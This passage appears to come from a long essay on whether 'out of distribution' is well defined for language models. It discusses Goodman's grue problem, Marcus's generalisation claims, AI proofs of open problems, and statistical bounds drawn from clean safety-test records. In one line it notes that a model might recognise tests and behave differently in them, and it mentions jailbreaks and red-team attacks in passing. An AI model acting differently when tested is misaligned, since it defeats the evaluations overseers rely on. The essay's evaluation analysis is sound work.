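In the second condition, the models wrote the intermediate steps correctly and then gave the wrong answer. Models trained on rotation followed by shift and tested on shift followed by rotation wrote the wrong steps but always gave the right answer, because the two operations produce the same result in either order (APPLE becomes CCYRN). Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models were reproducing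 patterns from training, and that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

The two results of 0 percent are poor evidence for this. A model trained without any examples of a shift cannot work out what one does, and a person given an undefined symbol would fail too. The new combination is a better test, since the training data included both operations. But it included only three pairs, which may have been too few to make the models learn each operation as a separate part that can be used in any combination.

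Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. Suppose the loss, a measure of error, always lies between 0 and B. Let Δ be the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. With high probability,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training data grow

If every test puzzle uses a pair of operations that never occurs in training, the two distributions do not overlap and Δ is 1. The theorem then bounds the test loss by 2B plus the other terms, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed B. This bound is consistent with the models failing on new combinations but does not predict it, so evidence that they fail has to come from the experiments.

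To test whether their findings held beyond tiny models, Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiments with models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on puzzles that those models had previously answered at random. The results followed similar trends, which weakens the objection that the original models had too few parameters for the findings to apply to large ones.

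The objection is stronger when it is about variety. The 3-billion-parameter model had learned only from letter puzzles, while a general-purpose model has seen an enormous range of operations combined in different ways. Zhao and colleagues accept that artificial puzzles may not capture the richness of natural language, and that they cannot measure how far a question lies from a commercial model's private training data. Large models have also proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so written reasoning does not fail on every new problem.

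Adding roughly 1.5 examples of the missing kind per 10,000 training examples was enough to fix the failures quickly. That is less than the 4 in 10,000 that Spiesberger and colleagues estimated for duplicates of an MBPP question. The two settings are too different for a direct comparison, but together they suggest that a very small amount of overlooked data can make an unfamiliar task familiar. It would be hard to rule out the presence of such data in a corpus of trillions of words.

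### The reference population behind each test

A corpus search compares each test question with a list of training items and counts an item as close if it poses the same task. For Olmo 3, the list covered one version's post-training data and a small sample of data from the earlier stages. A post-cutoff test uses the data a model's developer collected before a particular date as its reference population, so that population changes with every new model.

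For a vintage model, the population is the old text that libraries have kept and scanned, plus any later text the filters miss. Almost 98 percent of TypewriterLM's corpus is books from Harvard's library, a narrow selection of what people wrote before 1914. Only the letter puzzles come from a distribution the researchers could write down exactly, and no general-purpose model learned from that distribution.

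## Whether "in distribution" is well defined for a general-purpose model

The experiments on images and text gave different verdicts on the same test, depending on the population and the description that the researchers chose. A sceptic could go further and argue that, for a general-purpose model, the question "Is this input in distribution?" has no answer. The argument has three premises:

1. An input is in distribution only relative to a population and a way of describing the input.
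2. For a narrow model, the task determines both.
3. For a general-purpose model, nothing determines them.

If all three premises are true, there is no fact about whether a request to a general-purpose model is in distribution until someone chooses a population and a description. After that, the answer may be definite. The premise about narrow models is the weakest, but the conclusion follows without it.

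### Membership and probability

Even a probability that looks like a physical fact depends on how the situation is described. Most gamblers would give each face of an eight-sided die a probability of one in eight, but Höltgen points out that they do this by describing the die as symmetrical and ignoring the surface of the table and the name of the croupier. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon went into casinos with a device that used details other gamblers ignored to predict roulette better than the usual odds did.

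One could object that Venn's problem concerns probability, while "in distribution" concerns membership. Venn knew that John Smith was both English and consumptive, but not which group's statistics to apply to him. Whether a request belongs to the training population seems a simpler question, closer to whether a word is in a dictionary.

The two problems differ, but less than the objection suggests. Membership is easy to decide if the population is a list and only exact copies count, but that rule excludes almost every long request. A more useful rule must describe the request more loosely, and choosing that description is the difficulty Venn's doctor faced. People also ask about membership mainly because they want to apply a tested error rate to the new input, and that is a question about probability. As with Hájek's conditional probabilities, "in distribution for the bank's messages, sorted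 by subject" can be a complete statement, with no further fact about whether the message is simply in distribution.

### Whether a narrow task settles the matter

The dog-breed website has one task, which fixes the list of possible answers but leaves open whether the population includes puppies, drawings or photographs taken in another country.

Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, distinguish two inferences. The model infers from its training examples to new ones, and people infer that the setting in which they will use the model resembles the one in which they tested it. The usual i.i.d. and exchangeability assumptions cannot justify the second inference because they already assume that resemblance. This problem applies to single-task models as well as general-purpose ones.

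A narrow task rules out many ways of describing its inputs. The developer of a breed classifier and a customer might disagree about whether drawings are in distribution, but neither would sort the photographs by day of the week. With a general-purpose model, a request's language, subject, length and date all matter to some user, and so does whether the reply results in a transfer of money. The two kinds of model therefore differ in degree, with more descriptions relevant to the general-purpose one.

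Without a contrast between narrow and general-purpose models, the sceptic's conclusion that "in distribution" is not well defined applies to narrow models too. Engineers could still apply the label to narrow models for years with little trouble because they agreed on the choices it requires. For example, researchers who trained models on ImageNet agreed on whether sketches counted as in distribution.

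### The training set as a fixed list

A better objection is that a general-purpose model's training set determines the population. Anyone can download Olmo 3's training set, and a secret one is just as definite. On this view, there is a fact about whether an input is in distribution, even if outsiders don't know it.

The trouble is that a list of past cases does not determine which new cases belong with them. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented word, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* explains. Choose some future time t. An object is "grue" if

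it is examined before t and is green, or it is not examined before t and is blue

Suppose that every emerald examined before t is green. Then every one is also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two disagree about the first emerald examined after t, which would be green under the first and blue under the second.

Goodman argued that we cannot reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a second word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so to them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time.

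Training data leave the same kind of gap. If a model's data end in December 2025, every item fits both "text about the world" and "text written before 2026". A question about an election in 2026, like input (c), fits only the first description, and nothing in the data determines which description to use. Similarly, whether input (d) belongs with the emails in the training data depends on whether we describe it by its wording or by what the reply can do.

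### Goodman on similarity

Defining an input as in distribution if it is similar enough to the training items relies on the concept of similarity, which Goodman also criticized. He called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" in a 1972 essay that has appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). He argued that the future will always resemble the past in some way or other, because whatever point comes next on a graph, someone can draw a curve through it and all the earlier points.

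Counting shared properties does not help. Suppose that every set of things counts as a property, namely the property of belonging to that set. Among n things, any two then share exactly

2ⁿ⁻² properties

If every possible set of items counts as a property, and the only items are the four test inputs, then any two inputs share four properties. By this measure, the question about the fnurzle is exactly as similar to the repeated word as it is to the payment request. Adding a trillion training items makes the number of shared properties enormous but keeps it equal for every pair.

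When people compare things, they count only the properties that matter, and Goodman argued that which properties matter depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a bystander may group suitcases by colour and shape, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owners care about their destination.

Psychologists have since made similarity more precise. Amos Tversky's account starts with a list of salient features and weighs those that two things share against those that only one has. *Similarity* (2010), an essay on classification in biology, calls this the best general definition available, but notes that the result depends on which features are listed. The essay also describes an attempt in the 1960s and 1970s to classify organisms by computer without any theory. The groups changed with the choice of measurements, and biologists also had to choose how similar the members of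 a group must be. Bacteriologists tended to choose 70 percent, while others chose 90, 95 or 99 percent. A developer who flags inputs beyond a certain distance from the training data also has to choose what to measure and where to set the cutoff.

Perhaps the trained model determines which inputs are in distribution, since it treats some inputs alike and others differently, whatever anyone thinks about similarity. This is the most promising way to defend the idea that being in distribution doesn't depend on someone's choice of similarity measure. But "in distribution" would then describe the model's behaviour, which has to be tested on new inputs and can't be determined from the training set alone.

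Goodman's solution was to prefer "green" to "grue" because people have used "green" in many more past predictions, which makes it better "entrenched". Language, subject and style are entrenched descriptions of text, so it is sensible to start with them, but they may be the wrong ones for a particular model. With the *Jeopardy!* clues, the broadcast date hardly affected accuracy, while wordplay affected it a great deal.

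### What the label can still do

Goodman compared similarity to motion, which makes sense only relative to a frame of reference. But unlike "moving", the word "similar" becomes redundant once someone says how two things are similar, for instance that both are red. Much the same is true of "in distribution". A bank that sorts its messages by subject could say that a complaint about a card fee is in distribution, but it would tell its staff more by saying that such complaints make up 20 percent of the messages.

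The label still gives a usable answer when reasonable choices of description and population agree. For a large language model, a request in plain English for a pancake recipe is in distribution under almost any choice that people would seriously propose, and a whale's song converted into a string of digits is out of distribution under almost all of them. The sceptic is right that the label is meaningless when those choices disagree, which is unfortunately when people tend to use it.

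Others treat the question as a matter of degree. *At the Edge of Understanding* refers to a spectrum of "OOD-ness" that includes typing errors, unusual styles of language and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A word like "tall" is useful even though it has no exact boundary, because heights lie on one scale. The share of misspelled words also gives one scale, but the repeated word and the payment run differ from ordinary requests in unrelated ways. This makes "out of distribution" more like "healthy" than "tall". A patient can have a strong heart and weak lungs, so an anaesthetist who needs to know about the lungs needs more than a rating of overall health.

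Most of the confusion goes away if people specify the population in enough detail. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a benchmark for language models as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges, so changing only the judge changes the distribution. In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) could not see the model's training data, which reportedly ended in 2021. They tested it on product reviews and medical cases from datasets released in 2022, and used the more modest label "out-of-example", acknowledging that the model might have learned from similar data.

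The scores suggest the caution was justified. On the reviews, where guessing scored 20, ChatGPT and DeBERTa-L, an older model with 435 million parameters, both scored 60.6. On the medical cases, where guessing scored 4, ChatGPT scored 20.2 and DeBERTa-L 4.5. Both datasets were released too late to be in the training data, but the release date was a poor guide to how hard either would be.

Defining "out of distribution" by what predicts failure directly addresses most users' question, which is whether the model will fail. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, a 2025 paper, tries to predict from a model's internal workings whether each of its answers is correct. One of its altered tasks replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign in a question about prices. The experimenters used changes that lowered accuracy overall, but the predictor still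 has to identify which individual answers are wrong.

A developer could even do without the label. Spelda and Stritecky recommend a method from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, which combines the forecasts of several rival methods and gives far more weight to those with a better record. With m methods and n past forecasts, its success rate falls short of the best method's by at most

1.78 × √(ln m ÷ n)

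Suppose a company combines ten rules for predicting when its model will be wrong. After 1,000 checked answers, the combination is at most 8.5 percentage points behind the best rule, and after 100,000 it is less than one point behind. This holds however the inputs change, so the company doesn't have to define what is in distribution. But it must find out whether each answer was right, and if all ten rules are poor, the combination will be poor too.

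### The claim that models fail outside their distribution

Critics of language models often base their argument on the term "out of distribution". In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks can generalise within the distribution of their training data but tend to fail outside it. His example is a 2025 paper from Apple on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A Claude model solved the seven-disc version in less than 80 percent of attempts and almost never solved the eight-disc version.

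Marcus took the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi as a failure to reason beyond the distribution, but he also remarked that the web is full of code that solves the puzzle. The puzzle was therefore in distribution by subject and method, though it may have been outside by length, since seven discs take at least 127 moves and eight take at least 255. One of the paper's lead authors told Marcus that giving the models the solution procedure did not help, which suggests they had trouble carrying out many steps, not that they lacked the right examples. Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight discs. Describing the models' failures as "beyond the distribution" doesn't explain them.

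Part of the difficulty is whose experience counts. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, notes that "previously encountered situation" is ambiguous and separates two abilities:

- **System-centric generalisation** is the ability to handle situations that the system itself has not met.
- **Developer-aware generalisation** is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met.

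The distinction matters because a developer can prepare a system for a test without showing it the test. Olmo 3's midtraining data, for example, included imitations of a mathematics benchmark's training problems. A later problem of the same type might be new to the model even though its developers had anticipated that type. Chollet argues that unlimited training data let developers "buy" skill in this way, so a system can score highly while generalising little.

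Marcus's claim is false if it covers everything that is new to the system, because almost every long request is new and models handle many of them well. It is more plausible if it covers only situations that are also new to the developer. But developers who train on web-scale data have read only a tiny part of it. Olmo's developers unintentionally trained on half of a benchmark's logic puzzles, word for word, so a developer's surprise at a success is poor evidence that the task was new to the model.

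Chollet also ranks generalisation by how far new cases are from earlier ones. Local generalisation covers new cases from a known distribution, broad generalisation covers situations within a field that the system's creators could not foresee, and extreme generalisation covers tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. The scale is helpful for discussion, but Goodman's problem returns with extreme generalisation, because any two tasks share some abstract feature.

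### Labelling after the fact

The claim that models fail outside their distribution becomes circular if people decide what was outside by looking at the failures. Lin and colleagues describe a line of detection research in which samples count as out of distribution if the model misclassifies them and in distribution otherwise. This is a harmless way to train an error detector, but it would provide no evidence for Marcus's claim.

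Suppose a critic claims that a model makes more errors outside its training distribution, and marks 300 of 1,000 test questions as outside before seeing the results. The model gets 100 questions wrong. If 60 of the errors fall among those 300, the error rate is 20 percent outside and about 6 percent inside, which supports the claim. If only 30 do, the rate is 10 percent in both groups, and the claim has failed. But if the critic waits for the results and marks the 100 questions the model got wrong as outside, the error rate will be 100 percent outside and zero inside, even if the model made its mistakes at random.

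When a model solves a supposedly new problem, a critic can likewise say that something similar must have been in the training data. That will often be true, given how many reworded duplicates Spiesberger and colleagues found. But if someone can decide case by case that failures are out of distribution and successes are in distribution, no result could count against their claim.

Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, offer evidence of poor generalization that doesn't depend on defining "out of distribution". They vary simple problems while keeping their structure and difficulty the same, and find that even reasoning models' results fluctuate strongly. If a model solves one version and fails the next, the only reason to call the second version out of distribution would be the failure itself. It is more informative to say that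 the model has not reliably learned the general rule. This supports much of what Marcus has argued, in a form that a better model could refute.

Marcus has sometimes drawn the boundary between in and out of distribution. In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, for example, Davis and Marcus (2025) looked at how models performed on mathematics problems that were unlikely to have leaked into training.

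A test of the general claim has to specify the population, the description, the boundary and the expected drop in accuracy before anyone sees the results. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does much of this with OMEGA, a set of mathematics problems. For each kind of novelty, Ai2 trains a model by reinforcement learning on 1,000 specified problems. It then tests the model on harder versions of the same problems, on problems that combine two separately learned skills, or on problems where the practised strategy fails and a new one is needed. The results show how the model handles problems that are new relative to those 1,000. A strategy missing from them could still be common in the pretraining text, so a success would not show that the model invented it.

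### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics is now the hardest case for anyone who wants to use the label "in distribution". In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, including one that the mathematician Timothy Gowers had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. In October, it released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

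If "out of distribution" describes only inputs, it misses what was new about these problems. The Riemann hypothesis is a familiar input, since many web pages and textbooks state it, and the notation and the task of proving a stated theorem are familiar too. The proof was new, because nobody had one. As with the question about a later election, an ordinary input can require an answer that the training data do not contain.

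The proofs refute the claim that language models can only return what is already in their training data. They also refute any version of Marcus's claim on which unsolved problems are outside the distribution and models cannot solve them. Some of the proofs might still count as in distribution because the models combined known methods, but deciding this requires a test for when a method is new, and people need to agree on that test before they read the proof. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson credits the October papers with "clever new ideas". Marcus, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), calls the result amazing but doubts that it is technically innovative.

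*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) shows how hard it is to define the kinds of mathematics that suit the models. In August, Gowers observed that most of the famous results so far had been counterexamples, then asked what counts as one. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The negation is that, for every number N, some larger odd number is not such a sum. Vinogradov found an N for which this fails, so his theorem is formally a counterexample, though no mathematician would call it that. Gowers expected this pattern to become outdated quickly, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis three months later was not a counterexample under any definition.

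There is also a theoretical reason not to dismiss a result because the model "only used what was in the data". All the consequences of a set of axioms are in some sense already in the axioms, yet finding them can take centuries. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define epiplexity as a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They argue that computation can create information of this kind. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at board games using only the rules and games against itself. Models can then reuse such structure on unseen tasks, although Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task. If they are right, how far a theorem lies from the training data depends partly on how much computation the model can use, which comparing texts would not reveal.

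Other parts of Marcus's case still hold. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither the training data nor the failure rate, which left "zero idea of how generalizable the result is outside math". A high failure rate matters less in math because a proof checker lets a developer discard bad attempts. If a model found a correct proof only once in a thousand independent tries, 5,000 tries would still have a better than 99 percent chance of producing one. A doctor or a payments department has no equivalent checker and may get only one try. Marcus also stresses that Alpöge guided the models for months, so part of the achievement belongs to a human expert.

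Whether a model has succeeded also depends on who is judging. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the October release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. In their view, a proof becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and human attention is too scarce to do that for 722 manuscripts at once. This is a serious objection to the proofs' value to mathematicians, but it doesn't make the theorems false. By the standard of a proof checker, the models have already succeeded on the problems whose proofs it accepts, but the mathematical community has not yet judged most of the manuscripts.

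A fixed list of problems shows a model's reliability more clearly than a release of its successes, because the failures stay on the list and nobody can reclassify them afterwards. First Proof is a series of research-level questions for AI systems. In the results of its second batch, published in June 2026, the best model got six or seven of the ten questions basically right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). Newer models would presumably do better.

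## What a clean test record shows about failures in use

Developers often support a safety claim by listing tests on which the model made no serious mistake. Suppose a developer tests a payment agent on 3,000 requests before release, some genuine and some fraudulent, and it handles every one correctly. The agent will be sold to many companies, which together will send it ten million requests a day, and the developer wants to know how many it might get wrong.

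### What zero failures in 3,000 tests supports

Suppose the agent fails on a share p of the requests in the test distribution, and each test is an independent draw from it. A single test is clean with probability 1 − p, so n tests in a row are clean with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

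p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 3,000 clean tests, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AI safety tests and credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising it in 1983.

The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate could be zero. But the clean record doesn't rule out a rate just under 0.1 percent, which would mean almost 10,000 failures a day.

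The formula that many evaluators use for error bars doesn't work when a test records no failures. It estimates uncertainty from the spread of the results, and a perfect record has no spread, so the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this wrongly suggests certainty, and recommend other methods for small tests. One of these methods starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, and it also gives a bound of 0.1 percent for the payment agent. One of their examples is a tool-use test with only 20 questions. A model that got all 20 right could still have an error rate of up to 14 percent.

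The 3/n bound also requires independent tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, looked at DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong, and allowing for this made the standard error three times as large. If the payment agent's 3,000 tests were 300 situations in ten wordings each, and the agent always treated the ten wordings alike, the developer would have only 300 independent tests and a bound of 1 percent.

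A test record can also look clean because the evaluator missed failures. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, lists errors by its automatic evaluator among its main sources of uncertainty. If the payment agent's evaluator misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate doubles to 0.2 percent.

Even when all these conditions hold, a clean record provides little evidence about very rare failures. A clean record of 3,000 tests is about 4.5 times as probable if the agent's failure rate is 0.05 percent than if it is 0.1 percent, which helps an auditor decide between the two. The same record is only 1.015 times as probable at 0.0005 percent as at 0.001 percent, so it tells the auditor almost nothing about which rate is right, although 0.001 percent would still mean 100 failures a day. Kaur compared eight sets of safety tests by this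 kind of calculation and found them large enough for common harms, but about a thousand times too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### When use differs from testing

The bound of 0.1 percent applies to the test distribution. To carry it over to actual use, let P(x) be the probability of request x in testing, Q(x) its probability in use, and f(x) the chance that the agent fails on it. Then

failure rate in use = sum of Q(x) × f(x) over all requests

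If no request is more than 20 times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most 20 times the failure rate in testing. A bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate in testing therefore becomes a bound of 2 percent in use.

Requests to pay a supplier whose bank details have just changed might make up 0.5 percent of the tests and 10 percent of real requests. The agent could fail on a fifth of these requests and still be within the 0.1 percent bound set by the clean record. In use, the same weakness would cause failures on 2 percent of all requests, or 200,000 a day. The developer would need 60,000 clean tests to bring the bound on failures in use back to 0.1 percent, but far fewer if the tests matched real use more closely.

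This correction assumes that f(x) stays the same and only the frequencies change, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* calls covariate shift. The assumption fails if x covers only the wording, because a message that was genuine in the tests can come from a fraudster once the model is in use. It also fails if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

No multiplier helps with a kind of request that never appears in the tests. Suppose 0.5 percent of real requests come with handwritten invoices, and the tests included none. The agent might fail on all of them, so if the other requests are distributed as in the tests, the bound becomes

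0.995 × 0.1 percent + 0.005 × 100 percent ≈ 0.6 percent

That allows 60,000 failures a day. Even a million more clean tests of the original kind would leave the bound just above 0.5 percent. But 300 clean tests on handwritten invoices would limit the failure rate for those invoices to 1 percent, cutting their contribution to the bound from 0.5 percent to 0.005 percent.

The hard part is thinking of handwritten invoices before release and seeing a reason to test them separately from other invoices.

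### Smaller groups and single requests

A company that mostly pays builders may not care about the agent's average over all payments. Suppose the developer sorts the 3,000 tests into 100 equally common kinds. Each kind has 30 tests, so the bound on its failure rate is 3/30, or about 10 percent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent for every kind would take 300,000 clean tests. Reichenbach's preference for narrow classes also required more data.

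The 10 percent figure also follows from the overall limit. If the overall failure rate is at most 0.1 percent, a kind of request that makes up 1 percent of the test distribution can't fail more than 10 percent of the time, because those failures alone would push the overall rate over the limit. This works for any group of requests, including one that nobody thought of beforehand. But for a group that makes up 0.1 percent of the test distribution, the bound is 100 percent. The agent could fail on every request in that group, and the developer would still have had about a 5 percent chance of a clean record. Most individual requests make up a far smaller share than that, so the clean record alone puts no useful limit on the chance of failure for any one of them.

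Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) show in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that better statistical methods can't remove this difficulty. They study methods that predict a range, for example that a patient's blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 points. Existing methods can make such predictions correct for 95 percent of patients on average, assuming only that old and new patients come from the same distribution. But the predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right more often for older patients.

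Patients would prefer a 95 percent guarantee for their own case. Researchers had already proved that this is impossible without further assumptions when patients' characteristics vary continuously. The data can never rule out a sudden change at one patient's exact combination of age, weight and symptoms, so a method that guarantees coverage for every patient has to give ranges that are infinitely wide on average.

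Barber and colleagues therefore weakened the requirement to 95 percent accuracy within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude method meets it by giving ranges wide enough to contain the right answer 99.5 percent of the time overall. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5 percent of it. But ranges this wide may not be useful, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions.

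They also found two kinds of guarantee that can be useful. One applies to a list of groups chosen in advance, such as men under 25. The other applies to groups of similar patients, as long as the patients' descriptions are simple enough for the amount of data. If each description contains more than about twice as many numbers as there are patients, this second guarantee is no better than the crude method. With 3,000 tests, that limit is about 6,000 numbers, and a language model's internal description of a text can easily contain thousands.

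These theorems don't apply exactly to text, because the same message can recur. If customers often send the agent an identical payroll request, the developer can test that request as many times as necessary. But most long requests never recur, and the developer needs an assumption to connect those with the tests. A natural assumption is that the agent fails about equally often on similar requests, but then someone has to decide which similarities matter, as Goodman insisted.

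### The population behind a benchmark

The calculations so far assume that the tests came from some distribution. For benchmarks, it is often unclear which one. Miller handles this by supposing that the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. An evaluator can then treat a score as an estimate of an underlying skill, with an error bar. The super-population is the same device as Fisher's hypothetical population, and Berk and Freedman's objection applies to it too.

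Miller's super-population assumption is most useful for comparing two models on the same questions. Miller calculates, for example, that under reasonable assumptions a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a three-point difference reliably. Such calculations help developers avoid relying on a lead that could be due to chance. A safety claim also requires the super-population to resemble what users will send.

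Seven months before Miller's paper, researchers at Microsoft questioned whether such a population exists. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) argue that the distribution of all possible prompts for a given use is usually not well defined, and that no single distribution is correct for every user. In their example, seven of a benchmark's 12 prompts are about mathematics, so the model that is best at mathematics wins, but giving those prompts less weight changes the winner. On real benchmarks, different weightings changed scores by as much as 10 percent and moved models by up to five places in a ranking of 14.

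Their check would be uninformative for the payment agent, because an agent that passes every test scores 100 percent under any weighting. A different weighting would change only how high the true failure rate could be, which can't be read from the score.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary from NIST, the US standards agency, separates two quantities that a score might be meant to measure. It defines benchmark accuracy as how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as how well it would do on the broader set of similar questions. The second definition depends on which questions count as similar.

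Confusing a model's score on a fixed set of problems with its expected score on new ones can make error bars too wide or too narrow. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites a study of programming tests in which a model attempted each problem several times. When researchers treated all the attempts as independent, the interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set and about half as wide as it should have been for new problems. This happened because the model solved many of the problems either almost always or almost never. Repeating those problems gives nearly the same total each time, but it doesn't show how the model would do on a different set.

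The developer of the payment agent could make the same mistake by running each of the 3,000 requests 100 times. If all 300,000 runs were clean, the average failure rate on those 3,000 requests would be below 0.001 percent. The upper bound on the failure rate for new requests would still be about 0.1 percent, because the agent might fail every time on one request in a thousand, and the developer's sample might include none of those.

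Evaluators can avoid the hypothetical population by listing the actual cases and choosing some at random. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends this and uses PRISM, a collection of conversations that users themselves rated, to show what can happen otherwise. Without a proper random sample, the average rating was off by about as much as in a typical opt-in online survey. As Meng's formula predicts, collecting more ratings did not remove the bias, and the 95 percent intervals included the true value much less often than they should have.

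Many benchmarks don't meet that standard. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports on a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that 27 percent of the benchmarks used whatever data were convenient for at least part of the sample. Only 16 percent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Random sampling from a benchmark supports claims only about that benchmark, and safety benchmarks disagree with one another. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five of them and concluded that their scores depend on the testing procedure and are not intrinsic properties of a model. Kaur similarly argues that the same model's harm rate can change with the prompts, the scoring rule or the assumed attacker. A developer who reports "no failures in 3,000 tests" should therefore also report how the tests were chosen and what counted as a failure.

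### Worst-case claims

One way to deal with an uncertain population is to make a claim that holds for many populations. The 2 percent bound holds for every distribution in which no request is more than 20 times as common as in testing, so users can change what they send without making it false, as long as they stay within that limit.

This makes the bound weaker. If the developer allows for any mixture of the 100 kinds of request, a kind that made up 1 percent of the tests could make up all of the use. That is a factor of 100, which raises the bound to 10 percent. The developer also has to defend the chosen factor. Records of how customers' requests have varied can help, but a new product has none.

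Fraud makes any fixed factor hard to justify. If one fraudster finds a message that gets a false invoice past the agent, others can send it thousands of times. A request that was practically absent from the tests then becomes common because it works.

Developers can instead search for failures directly, by hiring people to attack the agent. Kaur shows why a good search can provide as much evidence as many ordinary tests. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. A failed attack is then nine times as probable with the safe model. If an unsafe model fails on one ordinary prompt in a thousand and a safe one on one in two thousand, about 4,400 prompts without a failure would provide the same evidence. Kaur's figures are illustrative, and a developer rarely knows how often a team would succeed against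 each type of model. If the team would succeed equally often against both, a failed attack provides no evidence about which type the developer has.

The strongest worst-case claims cover every input in a defined set, however rare. If customers can send only 400 fixed commands and the agent always responds to each in the same way, the developer can test all 400. When the set is too large to test in full, someone has to prove the claim. For example, ordinary software could block any transfer above £10,000 until a person approves it. If that software is correct and the agent cannot bypass it, no message can make the agent send a larger sum without approval, including messages nobody anticipated.

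Such a claim needs no reference population, but it covers only what someone can define exactly. The software can check the size of a transfer but not whether the invoice is honest, and a fraudster could ask for £9,000 several times. Similarly, a proof might show that no small change to a photograph's pixels will alter an image classifier's answer, but fog or a new camera may change the photograph in other ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a robustness guarantee may depend on assumptions about an attacker that don't follow from natural changes in the data.

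### Separate guarantees for each group

A developer who expects the mix of requests to change can test each kind separately and report a bound for each. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compares this with reporting a single bound for a stated mix. A bank that handles mainly international transfers can later reweight the separate bounds to get one for its own mix, without repeating the tests. A single bound pools all the tests and suits a customer whose mix is known and stable.

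Guaranteeing the same standard separately for every group takes many tests, as the figure of 300,000 showed. Concentrating on the groups where mistakes do the most damage makes more sense. The developer might use 3,000 tests for large transfers to new accounts and accept a bound of 10 percent for small transfers to suppliers that the company has paid for years.

Like the calibrated forecasts discussed earlier, a guarantee for a group is an average over that group. It also depends on the requests within the group staying much the same. Large transfers to new accounts may be mostly property purchases when the developer runs the tests and mostly fraud a year later. The developer could divide the group again, but each part would then have fewer tests.

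### Operating domains and intended purpose

Makers of automated vehicles limit their claims to a declared operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. The domain might include certain motorways in daylight, below a given speed and without snow. A vehicle can check many of these conditions with a map, a clock and its sensors, and it can hand over to a driver or stop safely when they no longer hold.

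Defining the domain in which a car may drive itself gives testers a definite range of conditions to cover and makes it clear when the system has left that range. The car is less useful as a result, since it won't drive itself in snow. The definition also doesn't determine how often each situation occurs within the domain. The white trailer against a bright sky in Gal's account of the first fatal crash could easily fall within a domain defined as clear weather and daylight.

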